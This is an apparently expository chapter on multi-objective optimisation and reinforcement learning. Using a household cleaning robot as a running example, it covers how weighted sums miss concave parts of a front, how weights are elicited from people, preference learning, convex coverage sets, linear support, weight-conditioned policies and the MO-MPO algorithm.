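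### Designs that nobody can mix

Engineers often can't use the coin toss, since someone who builds a single aircraft wing can't build half of one design and half of another. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* tests this case on fronts given by formulas, so errors in the search for the best design can't affect the results. On the concave front for two costs described earlier, a sweep of 99 weights selected only the two ends. Raising the weight on the first cost from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the selection from the design with the worst first cost to the design with the worst second cost. No weight selects the balanced design on the front, where each cost is about 0.56.

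The study also tried formulas that can reach the middle of this front. One penalises the largest weighted cost, and its solutions covered almost the whole front. Another multiplies a satisfaction score for each cost, and its solutions clustered around the balanced design.

A third formula uses fuzzy logic, which turns verbal rules into scores, and its results depended heavily on the wording of the rules. The specifier names a reference design, and a rule rates designs that are close to it on both costs. When the rating was "tolerable", the formula always selected the same end of the front, but when it was "desirable", moving the reference moved the selected design along the whole front. A specifier who replaces weights with another formula to reach a concave part of the front therefore has to learn how that formula's settings affect the selection.

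### Recognising a dent from the results

Someone who raises λ step by step sees the robot's cleaned area fall straight from 80 m² to 40 m². Perhaps no policy lies between B and C, or perhaps one does, but the steps were too coarse to find it or it lies in a concave part of the front.

To check that coarse steps in λ did not skip a policy, the specifier can run the optimiser once more at λ = 66.7, where B and C both score 13.3. Any policy above the line from B to C would score more than that. If the optimiser is reliable and finds no such policy, any undiscovered policy must lie on or below the line.

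This also limits how good a hidden policy can be. A hidden policy that cleans 60 m² must use at least 0.7 kWh, or it would lie above the line, and less than 1.0 kWh, or B would dominate it. A householder who wouldn't want 60 m² even for 0.7 kWh can stop looking for a policy with that area. Otherwise, the householder has to search without weights, for example by looking for the lowest electricity use among policies that clean at least 60 m², which for the robot finds E.

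## Asking people for weights

Even if some weights select the policy the user wants, the specifier still has to find them. Few householders know how many square metres of clean floor a kilowatt-hour is worth to them. The specifier therefore asks an easier question and calculates λ from the answer.

### Importance ratings

The easiest question to ask people is how important each objective is. The best-known procedure of this kind is the simple multi-attribute rating technique (SMART), which the psychologist Ward Edwards published in 1977. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe the steps in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (1978). People score every option on every objective, giving 0 to the worst available level and 100 to the best. They then give the least important objective 10 points and rate the others as multiples of it. Dividing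 each importance rating by the total gives weights that sum to one.

Suppose the householder gives electricity 10 points and clean floor 30, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The scores cover the robot's full ranges of 100 m² and 2 kWh, which means that

λ = (0.25 / 0.75) × (100 / 2) = 16.7

and the robot runs A. The householder might well have given the same ratings if the robot used at most 1 kWh, or as much as 10 kWh. In those cases λ would have been 33.3 or 3.3.

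*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that people often make when they state how objectives trade off. Keeney defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a lower result on another. By this definition, "clean floors are three times as important as electricity" is not a value trade-off, because it doesn't say how much of each is being traded.

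### Trade-off questions

Trade-off questions ask for the amounts directly. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out the version that goes back to Keeney and Raiffa. The specifier fixes a worst and a best level for each objective and describes some imaginary options, each with one objective at its best level and the others at their worst. The option that the person likes most shows which objective matters most over its range. For each other objective k, the specifier then asks what level of the top objective would be just as good as the best level of k, with everything else at its worst. If that level lies a share v of the way from worst to best, and value rises in a straight line as a weighted sum requires, then

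weight of k = v × weight of the top objective

For the robot, the two imaginary options are 100 m² for 2 kWh and 0 m² for 0 kWh, which are also policies A and D. Suppose the householder prefers A, so area is the top objective. The specifier then asks how much a robot that uses 2 kWh would have to clean to be just as good as one that stays off. If the answer is 60 m², v is 0.6 and the weights are 0.625 for area and 0.375 for energy. This gives λ = 0.6 × 100/2 = 30, so saving 2 kWh is in effect worth as much to the householder as cleaning 60 m².

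Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt object that such questions are sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic. Sun and colleagues examine another problem, anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little. A householder who starts at 0 m² and works upwards might stop at 50 m² instead of 60, which would lower λ to 25. They gave 336 people a questionnaire about choosing an apartment based on three attributes and found that anchoring significantly affected the weights. Adding a second set of questions, which compared every attribute with the least important one, reduced the bias. This can't help with the robot, because with two objectives both sets contain the same single question.

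### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the person imagines an option with every objective at its worst level and decides which objective to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it.

The robot's imaginary worst option cleans nothing and uses 2 kWh. The specifier asks whether the householder would rather go from 0 to 100 m² or from 2 to 0 kWh, and how many points the other swing deserves if the preferred one gets 100. Suppose the householder picks the clean floor and gives the electricity saving 60 points. The weights are then 100/160 = 0.625 and 60/160 = 0.375, and

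λ = (60 / 100) × (100 / 2) = 30

With these ranges λ is half the number of points, so any answer between 40 and 100 selects B.

The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* calls swing weighting the critical element of the method. According to Designing Buildings' *Multi criteria decision analysis*, the Treasury's 2020 manual on appraising public spending permits swing weighting if an experienced facilitator leads it. The manual rejects simple weighting and scoring as an objective method.

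### Do people take the range into account?

The calculation of λ divides by the range of energy, so the householder's answer has to change when that range changes. If an objective's range doubles and everything else stays the same, its points should double. Its weight then grows from w to 2w/(1 + w), because the weights must sum to one.

Suppose the specifier asks about a swing from 4 to 0 kWh, to cover an older model that uses more electricity. This swing saves twice as much electricity, so the householder should give it 120 points for every 100 points for the floor. Then λ = (120/100) × (100/4) = 30, as before. If the householder still gives it 60 points, λ = 15 and the robot runs A.

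Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment. They taught SMART to 24 psychology students and explicitly told them to take the ranges into account. The students weighted six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a gas plant. The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute in each problem, such as the number of break-ins per year, and had the students set the weights again. Four students could not follow the instructions. The other 20 gave 40 new weights, of which 19 had moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five not at all, and only one of the 40 was correct. The required changes were small, however, and the students' weights led to a different choice from the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

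In a second experiment, the researchers made the change larger and the problem simpler. Three cars differed in fuel economy and weight, and fuel economy was twice as important as weight. The researchers told 34 other students that a discovery had doubled every car's miles per gallon, and asked whether the importance weights should change. The correct ratio was now four to one. Five students gave that ratio, but 24 said the importance weights should not change.

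This result is less clear than it looks, because the expected answer is correct only if every extra mile per gallon is worth the same. A driver who thinks about fuel bills would disagree, since going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons over 100 miles, but going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. Some students may therefore have had a good reason not to raise the weight.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people think of an objective's importance as fairly stable. Someone who says that money always matters most probably has an ordinary range of prices in mind and sees no reason to revise the statement for each new set of options.

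Later studies found the same tendency and measured its size. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods, and people adjusted their weights too little with both. The error was smaller when a regression procedure calculated the weights from judgements of whole options than when people gave ratios of importance directly. With two objectives, the study's index of range sensitivity is the actual change in the ratio of the weights divided by the required change. The index is 0 if people ignore a change in range and 1 if they adjust fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the average index in Von Nitzsch and Weber's study as 0.34.

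Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared importance ratings, swing weighting and trade-off questions in two experiments. The importance ratings did not respond to the range. The other two methods did, though less than they should have. Monat lists the index values from Fischer's study, and one can apply them to the householder who gave 60 points for a range of 2 kWh and now sees a range of 4 kWh:

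| Method | Index in Fischer's study | Points for energy | λ | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | 0.12 | 67 | 16.8 | A |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 97 | 24.3 | B |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 98 to 107 | 24.5 to 26.7 | B |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 120 | 30 | B |

Fischer's explanation is that people respond more to ranges when the task makes them compare an amount of one attribute with an amount of another. A later experiment, reported in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013), supports this. Lin added the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare objectives two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. In the bottom-up version Lin used, people evaluate the options before they weight the objectives. The resulting weights, like direct ratios, still responded significantly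 less to ranges than swing and trade-off weights did. Evaluating the options first apparently doesn't make people sensitive enough to ranges if they are still asked about importance.

Choosing between swing weighting and trade-off questions is harder. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. Anchoring on the worst level could produce this effect. Swing weighting seems to err in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which it gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the others. A specifier can therefore ask both questions and treat the answers as rough limits. If the householder gives the electricity saving 70 points in swing weighting but answers 50 m² to the trade-off question, λ is probably between 25 and 35, and the robot runs B at either limit.

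### Scales that do not depend on the options

Monat instead concludes from the same experiments that if people won't adjust their importance ratings to the range, the range should stay fixed. In Monat's example, a buyer compares cars that cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars and gives price a weight of 0.7. If the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins easily, although the most expensive is better in every other respect and costs only 200 dollars more.

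Monat would ask the buyer which price would be excellent and which would be terrible, regardless of the cars on offer. If the answers are $12,000 and $20,000, the three cars score between 4.9 and 5.1 for price, and the most expensive car wins. Monat calls this a global scale and combines it with ordinary importance ratings.

Suppose the householder considers 120 m² excellent and 20 m² terrible, and 0.5 kWh excellent and 3 kWh terrible. If both objectives are equally important, λ = 100/2.5 = 40 and the robot runs B. Adding a turbo mode that nobody wants no longer changes λ, because the specifier now divides by the householder's range from terrible to excellent instead of the range of the available policies.

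The method requires two extra questions for every objective, and λ depends on the answers. A householder who named 8 kWh instead of 3 as terrible would get λ = 13.3, and the robot would run A. People differ widely on such endpoints. When Monat asked 42 students and staff at an American university for a terrible price for a family car, the answers ranged from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars. The method also assumes that people have these endpoints in mind when they rate importance. Monat says this assumption still needs testing.

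Monat compared global scales with swing weighting using three similar cars. The most expensive car came first for all 42 participants with global scales and for 41 with swing weighting. The main difference was that swing weighting ranked the cheapest car above the middle one for six people. Monat counts this ranking as an error. But the middle car cost 100 dollars more than the cheapest and offered only one more mile per gallon and one more point for style, so a buyer could reasonably prefer to keep the 100 dollars. However, about two-thirds of the participants found importance ratings easier to give than swing weights.

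### Working out the weights from choices

A householder who can't say what a kilowatt-hour is worth can still say which of two results they prefer. If they prefer B to A, λ must be above 20, the rate at which the two policies tie. In general, if someone prefers **V** to **V′** and a weighted sum describes their preference, then

w₁·(V₁ − V′₁) + w₂·(V₂ − V′₂) + … + wₘ·(Vₘ − V′ₘ) > 0

Each answer rules out all the weight vectors that break this inequality.

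A few answers are enough if the specifier chooses the pairs well. Policies A and D tie at λ = 50, so a householder who prefers A to D has a λ below 50. If the same householder prefers B to A, λ lies between 20 and 50. Every value in that interval selects B, so the specifier can stop after two questions without knowing λ precisely.

People sometimes contradict themselves, especially when two options are almost equally good. Learning programs therefore usually treat each answer as evidence instead of as a strict limit. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers option 1 to option 0 is

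exp(S₁) / (exp(S₀) + exp(S₁))

where S₀ and S₁ are the scores of the two options. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as option 1 pulls ahead. The program looks for the scores that make the person's actual answers most probable.

### Comparisons under given weights

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses this model for tasks in which nobody has written down the rewards. A judge, called the teacher, sees two short stretches of behaviour and a weight vector, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The program learns a separate reward for each objective from many such answers, then trains a policy that accepts any weights as input.

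The method thus learns the rewards and takes the weights as given. Mu and colleagues assume that the teacher can compare any two stretches of behaviour under any weights without contradictions. They prove that such comparisons can recover every solution on a convex front. The teacher can also help find solutions in a dent in the front by judging one objective at a time, because these judgements show which policies dominate which.

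The method was tested on three standard problems, plus an energy store and a simulated motorway. It performed about as well as a program that received the true rewards on most of the standard problems, and better on the energy store and the motorway. But the teacher in these tests was a script that calculated its answers from the true rewards. Its answers contained no information that the other program lacked, so the better results must come from how the learned rewards affected training. The tests don't show that people can give such answers. The script gave 3,000 answers in each round of feedback, judging 300 pairs under each of ten weightings.

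The questions would be hard for a person to answer, as well as numerous. A householder would need a calculator to work out which of two cleaning runs is better with a weight of 0.03 on area and 0.97 on energy. They could easily say which run cleaned more floor or used less electricity, but those answers don't show how much cleaned floor a kilowatt-hour is worth to them.

### What comparisons can identify

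Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, do not assume that the weights are given. An expert compares two stretches of behaviour and can prefer one, call them equally good or call them incomparable. "Incomparable" is for pairs in which each option is better on a different objective. Many existing programs discard such answers, but Drago and colleagues use them as evidence of where the objectives conflict.

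In their model, the expert compares two options, each of which has a utility for every objective. The sum of the differences in utility across objectives determines how likely the expert is to prefer one option, and the spread of those differences determines how likely the expert is to call the pair incomparable. If the comparisons are varied enough, and each utility is a weighted sum of known features of the behaviour, then knowing the exact probability of each answer is enough to identify the summed utility and find the policy with the highest total.

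The separate objectives are harder to recover. With two objectives, the comparisons aren't enough to determine which utility belongs to which objective or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers. For example, one option might be better than another by 2 on the first objective and worse by 1 on each of the other two. Or it might be better by 1.73 on the first, worse by 1.73 on the second and equal on the third. In both cases the differences add up to zero and have the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers.

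A developer who learns objectives this way and later changes their weights may therefore not get the trade-off they intended. With three objectives, Drago and colleagues can guarantee Pareto-optimal policies only when the weights are close to equal, and approximately optimal policies otherwise. They also prove that with two or more objectives, fitting any model that treats incomparability this way is a non-convex problem, so a program may settle on utilities that are not the best fit.

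The cleaning robot avoids this problem because it measures area and electricity itself, so only λ is unknown. The limit matters when the objectives also come from people's judgements, as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

### Realistic options and the linear form

Learning λ from choices still requires options to choose between. Before training, the specifier doesn't know what the robot can do and may have to invent these options. A householder comparing 80 m² cleaned for 1 kWh with 100 m² for 2 kWh also needs to know which 20 m² would stay dirty. The householder could judge more easily after living with each policy for a week, but both policies must exist first.

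Some weighted sum must also fit the answers. The householder who has an allergic child and needs at least 60 m² cleaned prefers E to both B and C. No λ fits both answers, and asking more questions won't produce one.

The specifier notices the contradiction only if E is among the options. Without E, the same householder prefers B to every other policy, A to both C and D, and perhaps C to D because some clean floor is better than none. Any λ between 20 and 37.5 fits all these answers. The specifier would conclude that a weighted sum describes the householder's preferences well and would set λ to 30. The robot would then run B, which uses a third more electricity than E.

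## Adjusting weights after training, or choosing after seeing the results

A questionnaire gives the specifier a first value of λ, but the householder can judge that value only by what the trained robot does. If the floor stays too dirty or the bill is too high, the specifier changes λ and trains the robot again. Hayes and colleagues describe this loop as a common way to build such systems. For the reservoir, an engineer would choose a large penalty for floods, a penalty for every step in which the farms go short of water and a reward for electricity. The engineer would then train the system, watch how it operates the dam and revise the penalties and the reward until its behaviour is acceptable.

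Suppose the robot's engineer starts at λ = 1 and doubles λ after every run. The first five runs (λ = 1 to 16) all produce policy A. The sixth, at λ = 32, produces B, which uses half as much electricity, and the engineer may well stop there. Another run at λ = 64 would produce B again, and one at λ = 128 would produce a robot that stays off. Policy C never appears, although it is the best policy for any householder whose rate is between 66.7 and 100.

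### Five objections to trial and error

Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this loop. They are thinking of projects like the reservoir, where engineers choose the weights for a government. The objections apply differently if training takes little compute and the householder sets λ personally.

They argue that an engineer using trial and error sees only the policies that the chosen weights happen to select. An acceptable policy can be far worse than the best one. Fast training helps. A householder with a fast simulator could try every whole-number weight from 1 to 101 overnight and see A, B, C and D, but someone who stops at the first acceptable result will still miss the others.

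Hayes and colleagues illustrate the danger with a wet clutch, in which a piston has to engage the clutch quickly but smoothly. In 2012, researchers trained a controller on a single merged reward and got acceptable results. A 2013 study compared several utility functions with different settings, and some of its policies were better than the earlier ones. The study varied the functions as well as their settings, so it doesn't show how much a wider search over weights alone would have improved the policies.

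The loop of training and adjusting the weights also lets engineers decide how much flooding a government should accept in return for electricity. This objection does not apply when the householder sets the weight λ. The householder still has to guess how the robot will respond to a new value, but a wrong guess wastes only one run, which takes few resources.

Another objection is that a merged reward hides the reasons for a decision, as with the robot that smashed the vase. Training that takes little compute doesn't solve this, but the robot can learn from the merged reward and still keep a separate prediction for each objective (the value vector). The problem comes from discarding that vector, which a specifier who uses weights doesn't have to do.

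Some preferences don't fit any weighted sum, and reducing the compute needed for training doesn't help with those. The family with the allergic child could retrain the robot with a new λ every night for a year and never get policy E.

Finally, when preferences change, the engineer has to start again. A householder who can retrain the robot overnight loses little when a new tariff changes λ. The objection still holds when preferences change faster than the system can train. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) describes a mining company that sends vans of workers to different mines each morning. The best assignment depends on the latest metal prices, and working out a new one after every price change takes too long.

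### Changing the weights during a run

Language models are expensive to train, so their developers can't try a hundred weightings. One alternative is to change the weights during training. According to *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), earlier work used fixed weights or rules of thumb. The paper instead adjusts the weights based on how training is progressing. When nobody has stated a preference, one of its methods estimates how much of the model's overall improvement comes from learning each objective and redistributes the weights accordingly. The paper reports that dynamic weighting produced Pareto fronts that dominated those of the comparison methods on all objectives.

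*SAW* (2026) explains that fixed weights can waste training because a model masters some objectives sooner than others. Once almost every answer is short enough, for example, the remaining differences in the length reward are mostly noise, while the correctness reward still separates good answers from bad ones. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, does not solve this problem. *SAW* makes each weight proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its average. If two rewards have coefficients of 0.1 and 0.4, their weights become 0.2 and 0.8.

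Such weights no longer represent the user's exchange rate, because they depend on what the model still has to learn and change even if the user's preference stays the same. This approach suits a developer who wants every reward to be as high as possible. If two rewards still conflict at the end of training, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### The solutions that weights can select

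The mining company can avoid the loop by working out a set of van assignments in advance and picking one when it learns the day's prices. The set must contain a best assignment for every possible combination of prices. Roijers and colleagues call this a convex coverage set. In general, a set S of policies is a convex coverage set if, for every weight vector **w**,

highest **w**·**V** among the policies in S = highest **w**·**V** among all policies

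where **w**·**V** stands for the weighted sum. The definition asks for only one policy from each tie, so the set can be smaller than the full list of policies that some weights select.

For the robot, the smallest such set is A, B, C and D. The coin toss between B and C is unnecessary because it never scores more than the better of the two. E is missing because it lies in a dent in the front. Roijers and colleagues point out that mixtures of the policies in the set can also serve users whose utility isn't linear, as long as those users accept random choice and care only about averages.

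Leaving out solutions that no weighted sum would rank best can greatly shorten the list. Roijers and colleagues generated random problems in which 30 agents had to coordinate their actions under five objectives. On average, a set covering the whole Pareto front contained 51,745 solutions, and a convex coverage set, which can omit those solutions, contained 1,575.

### Choosing the next weights where the most could be gained

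A sweep over evenly spaced weights can waste most of its runs finding the same policy, as it did with the robot's policy A. Optimistic linear support, which Roijers and colleagues propose, uses the results so far to select the next weights to try.

It checks only corner weights, where two or more known policies tie for the highest score. Between two neighbouring corners, the best known policy stays the same. An undiscovered policy's lead over it changes at a constant rate as the weights move from one corner to the other, so the lead is largest at one of the corners. The computer scientist Hsien-Te Cheng proved the general version in 1988.

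The search begins by training for area alone, which gives A, and for energy alone, which gives D. These runs also show that no policy cleans more than 100 m² or uses less than 0 kWh. A and D tie at λ = 50, where both score 0. An undiscovered policy could at best clean 100 m² without electricity and score 100, so finding one would raise the score by at most 100 m².

Training at λ = 50 gives B, with a score of 30, and creates two new corners. A and B tie at λ = 20 with a score of 60, and B and D tie at λ = 80 with a score of 0. Since B had the highest score at λ = 50, every policy must satisfy

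area − 50·energy ≤ 30

At λ = 80, the best result within this limit would be 30 m² for no electricity, a possible gain of 30 m². At λ = 20, it would be 100 m² for 1.4 kWh, which would score 72, a possible gain of 12 m² over A and B. The possible gain is larger at λ = 80, so the next run uses that value and finds C, which scores 8.

C creates corners at λ = 66.7, where it ties with B, and at λ = 100, where it ties with D. The same calculation gives possible gains of 4.4 m² and 8 m². Three corners are left, and the search tries them in order of possible gain:

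| Run | λ | Possible gain (m²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (area alone) | – | A |
| 2 | Energy alone | – | D |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | B |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | C |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | Nothing new |
| 6 | 100 | 8 | Nothing new |
| 7 | 66.7 | 4.4 | Nothing new |

No untested corner remains, so the set is complete after seven runs. With two objectives, finding a set of n policies takes at most 2n − 1 runs: one to find each policy and one to check each of the n − 1 corners between them. Roijers and colleagues rank the corners by relative gain, which is the possible gain divided by the highest score still possible. For the robot, this would change only the order of the last three runs.

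The specifier can also stop early with a guarantee that evenly spaced weights don't provide. After the fourth run, the largest possible gain is 12 m², so the best of the four known policies is at most 12 m² worse than the best possible policy, whatever the householder's rate.

This guarantee assumes that every run finds the highest score for its weights. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) combined the method with neural networks and noted that nobody can bound the error of a network trained in this way. They still calculated the possible gain, but used it only to decide what to try next. Suppose the robot's run at λ = 50 had stopped at E, with a score of 22.5. The search would have taken 22.5 as the highest possible score there, although B scores 30. It could still have found B later, at the new corner between A and E, but the limits it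 calculated until then would have been too low.

Mossalam and colleagues also made later runs more efficient by starting each one from the network trained for the nearest reward weights, since similar weights usually lead to similar policies. Copying that network but resetting its last layer worked better than copying all of it, and much better than starting from scratch.

### One policy that takes the weights as an input

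A developer can train one policy that receives the weights along with its observations, instead of storing a separate policy for each interval of λ. Castelletti and others had published such a method by 2012, and Abels and others used a single neural network for it in 2019. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) added a convergence proof and a more efficient way to learn.

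One of their examples is a virtual assistant. A user who asks for the weather may want a full answer, but a driver who asks for directions wants a short one. The assistant should be able to switch between the two without retraining.

During training, the program draws random weights for each attempt and stores every step with its separate rewards. It can then replay the same step under many other weights, because it only has to add up the rewards differently. For each situation, action and weight vector, the network predicts a value vector. When the program updates a prediction for one weight vector, it compares the value vectors predicted for that weight vector and for others, and uses the one that scores highest under the weights it is updating for. Suppose the cleaning robot has discovered B while training at λ = 30, but still runs C at λ = 60. At λ = 60, B scores 20 and C scores 16, so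 the update can use B's value vector without waiting for the robot to discover B again at that weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a search problem with six objectives and 64 optimal solutions. Their method scored 0.987 and the earlier single-network method 0.914 on a coverage measure that equals 1 if a method finds all the optimal solutions and no others. In a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, their method roughly doubled the average weighted score. On Deep Sea Treasure, with the treasure values changed to make the front convex, the two methods were almost equal.

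### Does the policy follow the weights?

Changing the weights given to a policy may not change what it does, even if it was built to take them as input. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising the weight on an objective raises the result on that objective. For each of three games, they trained 30 policies, picked the best one and ran it with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. They then calculated the rank correlation between weight and result for each objective, which is 1 if the two always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

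| Game | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combinations 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Snake | Food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 |
| Multiplayer battle game | Deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

In Tetris, the weights worked as intended. When the researchers changed them in the middle of a game, from ignoring rotation to rewarding only rotation, the policy began to rotate pieces much more often after a short delay. But in Snake, putting more weight on corpses usually led to a worse result on corpses.

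If one objective's weight rises and the ratios between the other weights stay the same, an exact optimiser's policy can't do worse on that objective. The strongly negative correlation therefore points to a fault in the training or the reward, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect the design of the reward. Correlations near zero are harder to interpret, because even an exact optimiser's result can stay the same over a wide range of weights. The cleaning robot's area, for example, stays at 80 m² for every λ between 20 and 66.7.

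The usual measures of quality did not reveal the problem. In Snake and the battle game, an ordinary program that took no weights as input dominated a larger volume of outcomes than the policy that did, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have preferred the ordinary program, even though nobody can adjust it.

A common training shortcut can also weaken the link between weights and behaviour. When the program replays a stored step, it can replace the weights the user requested with the trade-off the system achieved. The idea comes from tasks with a target, where a robot that misses its target but reaches another spot has learned how to reach that spot. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) objects that a trade-off is not a target. If a simulated hopping robot falls over after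 a few steps, its movement gives little information about the balance of speed and energy the user requested, but the program learns from it as if the user had wanted that result.

Another flaw in the usual formula for the achieved trade-off is that it sets negative rewards to zero. It would turn a cleaning run with rewards of (80, −1.0) into a weight of 1 on area and 0 on energy, and would do the same to every other run that cleans anything. On four of the test tasks, all with an energy or control penalty, this made between 86 and 100 per cent of the replaced weights useless.

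Bonin and colleagues corrected the formula and compared training with and without replacement in 36 combinations of method and task. Replacement improved the results in one combination and worsened them in 19. In those 19, the policy achieved less than 90 per cent of the normal score for an average of 69 per cent of weight vectors, because it had learned only the few trade-offs it happened to achieve.

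Mixing the two sets of weights, three quarters from the user's request and one quarter from the achieved trade-off, reduced the neglected share to 6 per cent and brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to normal. All the tasks were simulations with two or three objectives, so the result may not hold for larger problems. The experiment also did not test randomly drawn weights, which Yang and colleagues' method uses in its replays.

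### Trucks whose priorities follow prices

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) combined linear support with a policy that takes weights as an input. Their simulated truck drives on a three-lane motorway and decides when to change lanes, speed up or keep a larger distance. Its three objectives are to arrive without a collision, save energy and save the driver's time.

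All three rewards are amounts of money, so a transport company that knows its prices doesn't have to guess the exchange rates between them. The weights are useful because prices differ between places and change over time. If electricity becomes twice as expensive, the company can double the weight on energy relative to the others and keep the same policy.

Pathare and colleagues chose the next weights with a method adapted from *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which estimates the possible gain at each corner from what the existing policies could achieve there if combined. After a million training steps, they ran the policy with 500 evenly spaced weight vectors at each of three traffic densities. The cheapest policies cost 0.0012 euros per metre, which matches the figure they calculated for a truck at the best constant speed.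 An earlier system with one merged reward had cost more per metre despite carefully tuned weights.

The researchers discarded every policy that caused a collision, because a truck that crashes early uses little energy and little of the driver's time. Some of the remaining policies often failed to reach the destination in time, so a company choosing among them still has to check requirements that the two cost figures don't cover. The tests were also limited to motorways, so they don't show how the truck would respond to new weights in a city.

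### What it costs to postpone the choice

With three objectives, a convex coverage set has about twice as many corners as solutions. Linear support therefore needs about three runs per solution, one to find it and two to check corners. In a test by Roijers and colleagues with 25 agents, the sets averaged 11 solutions for two objectives, 69 for three and 295 for four. A set of 69 would take about 200 runs. Their solver finished such runs quickly, but a robot that needed a night for each run would take more than six months. Yang and colleagues left linear support out of their tests with five and six objectives because they considered it intractable with more than three.

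A specifier can do fewer runs by accepting a small loss. In a larger problem with two objectives, allowing a loss of up to 1 per cent cut the average set from 44.5 solutions to 5.5 and the computing time from 71 seconds to 1.3. This helped much less with four objectives, where even allowing a 10 per cent loss left 222 of the 295 solutions.

A single policy that takes weights as an input needs no separate training run for each solution, but somebody has to check that it responds properly to different weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about 17 objectives for the purchase of a single tank, which would give about 5.3 million weight vectors.

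The user also has to choose among the policies. A householder can compare A, B, C and D in a short table and even try each for a week, but nobody can do that with 295 policies. Roijers and colleagues give this burden as a reason to prefer the smaller convex coverage set when a person makes the final choice. A slider for the weights makes the list easier to explore, although evenly spaced positions can put most of the choices at one end of the front.

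The pairwise questions from the previous section can shorten the list, and the householder now answers them by comparing policies that already exist. Each answer rules out some weights, and with them any policy that is best only under those weights. If the householder prefers B to A and B to C, only B is left.

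## Limiting each objective's influence on learning instead of weighting its reward

Sweeping the weights, refining them or training a policy that takes them as input works well only if the weights suit the size of the rewards. In 2020, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MO-MPO), which accepts rewards in any units. The specifier sets a limit, ε, on how far each objective may move the policy in one learning step. To make electricity count for less, the specifier lowers its limit.

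### One learning step

MO-MPO improves a policy in many small steps. At the start of each step, the program estimates action values separately for each objective. The action value Q_k(s, a) is the expected total of reward k if the system takes action a in situation s and follows its current policy afterwards. If the estimate for area instead assumed that the robot would ignore electricity from then on, it would be too high, because the finished policy has to serve both objectives.

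The program then takes each objective on its own and looks for a better action distribution, meaning a probability for each action in each situation. This distribution should raise the objective's expected value as much as possible without moving too far from the current policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(a)·ln(q(a)/π(a))

Here π is the current policy, q is the new distribution, and the sum runs over the actions. The divergence is zero when the two are equal, and it grows as q puts more probability on actions that π rarely takes. It depends only on probabilities, so the units of the reward don't affect it.

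Suppose the cleaning robot decides each morning between policies B and C, at first with equal probability. If one objective favours B, its budget determines how far its distribution may shift:

| Budget ε | Highest probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.001 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 57.1% |
| 0.1 | 72.0% |

Finally, the program fits one policy to all these distributions by minimising the sum of their divergences from it. The policy is usually a neural network, and a further limit on its total change keeps learning stable. The robot has only one decision to make, so fitting moves its policy towards the average of the distributions. If both budgets are 0.01, the distribution for area gives B a probability of 57.1 per cent and the one for electricity 42.9 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so the robot keeps choosing B and C equally often.

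A budget limits how far an objective can move the policy in one step. Over many steps, an objective with even a tiny budget can move the policy any distance if no other objective opposes it.

### Why the unit cancels out

The best distribution within the budget has the form

q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)·exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k)

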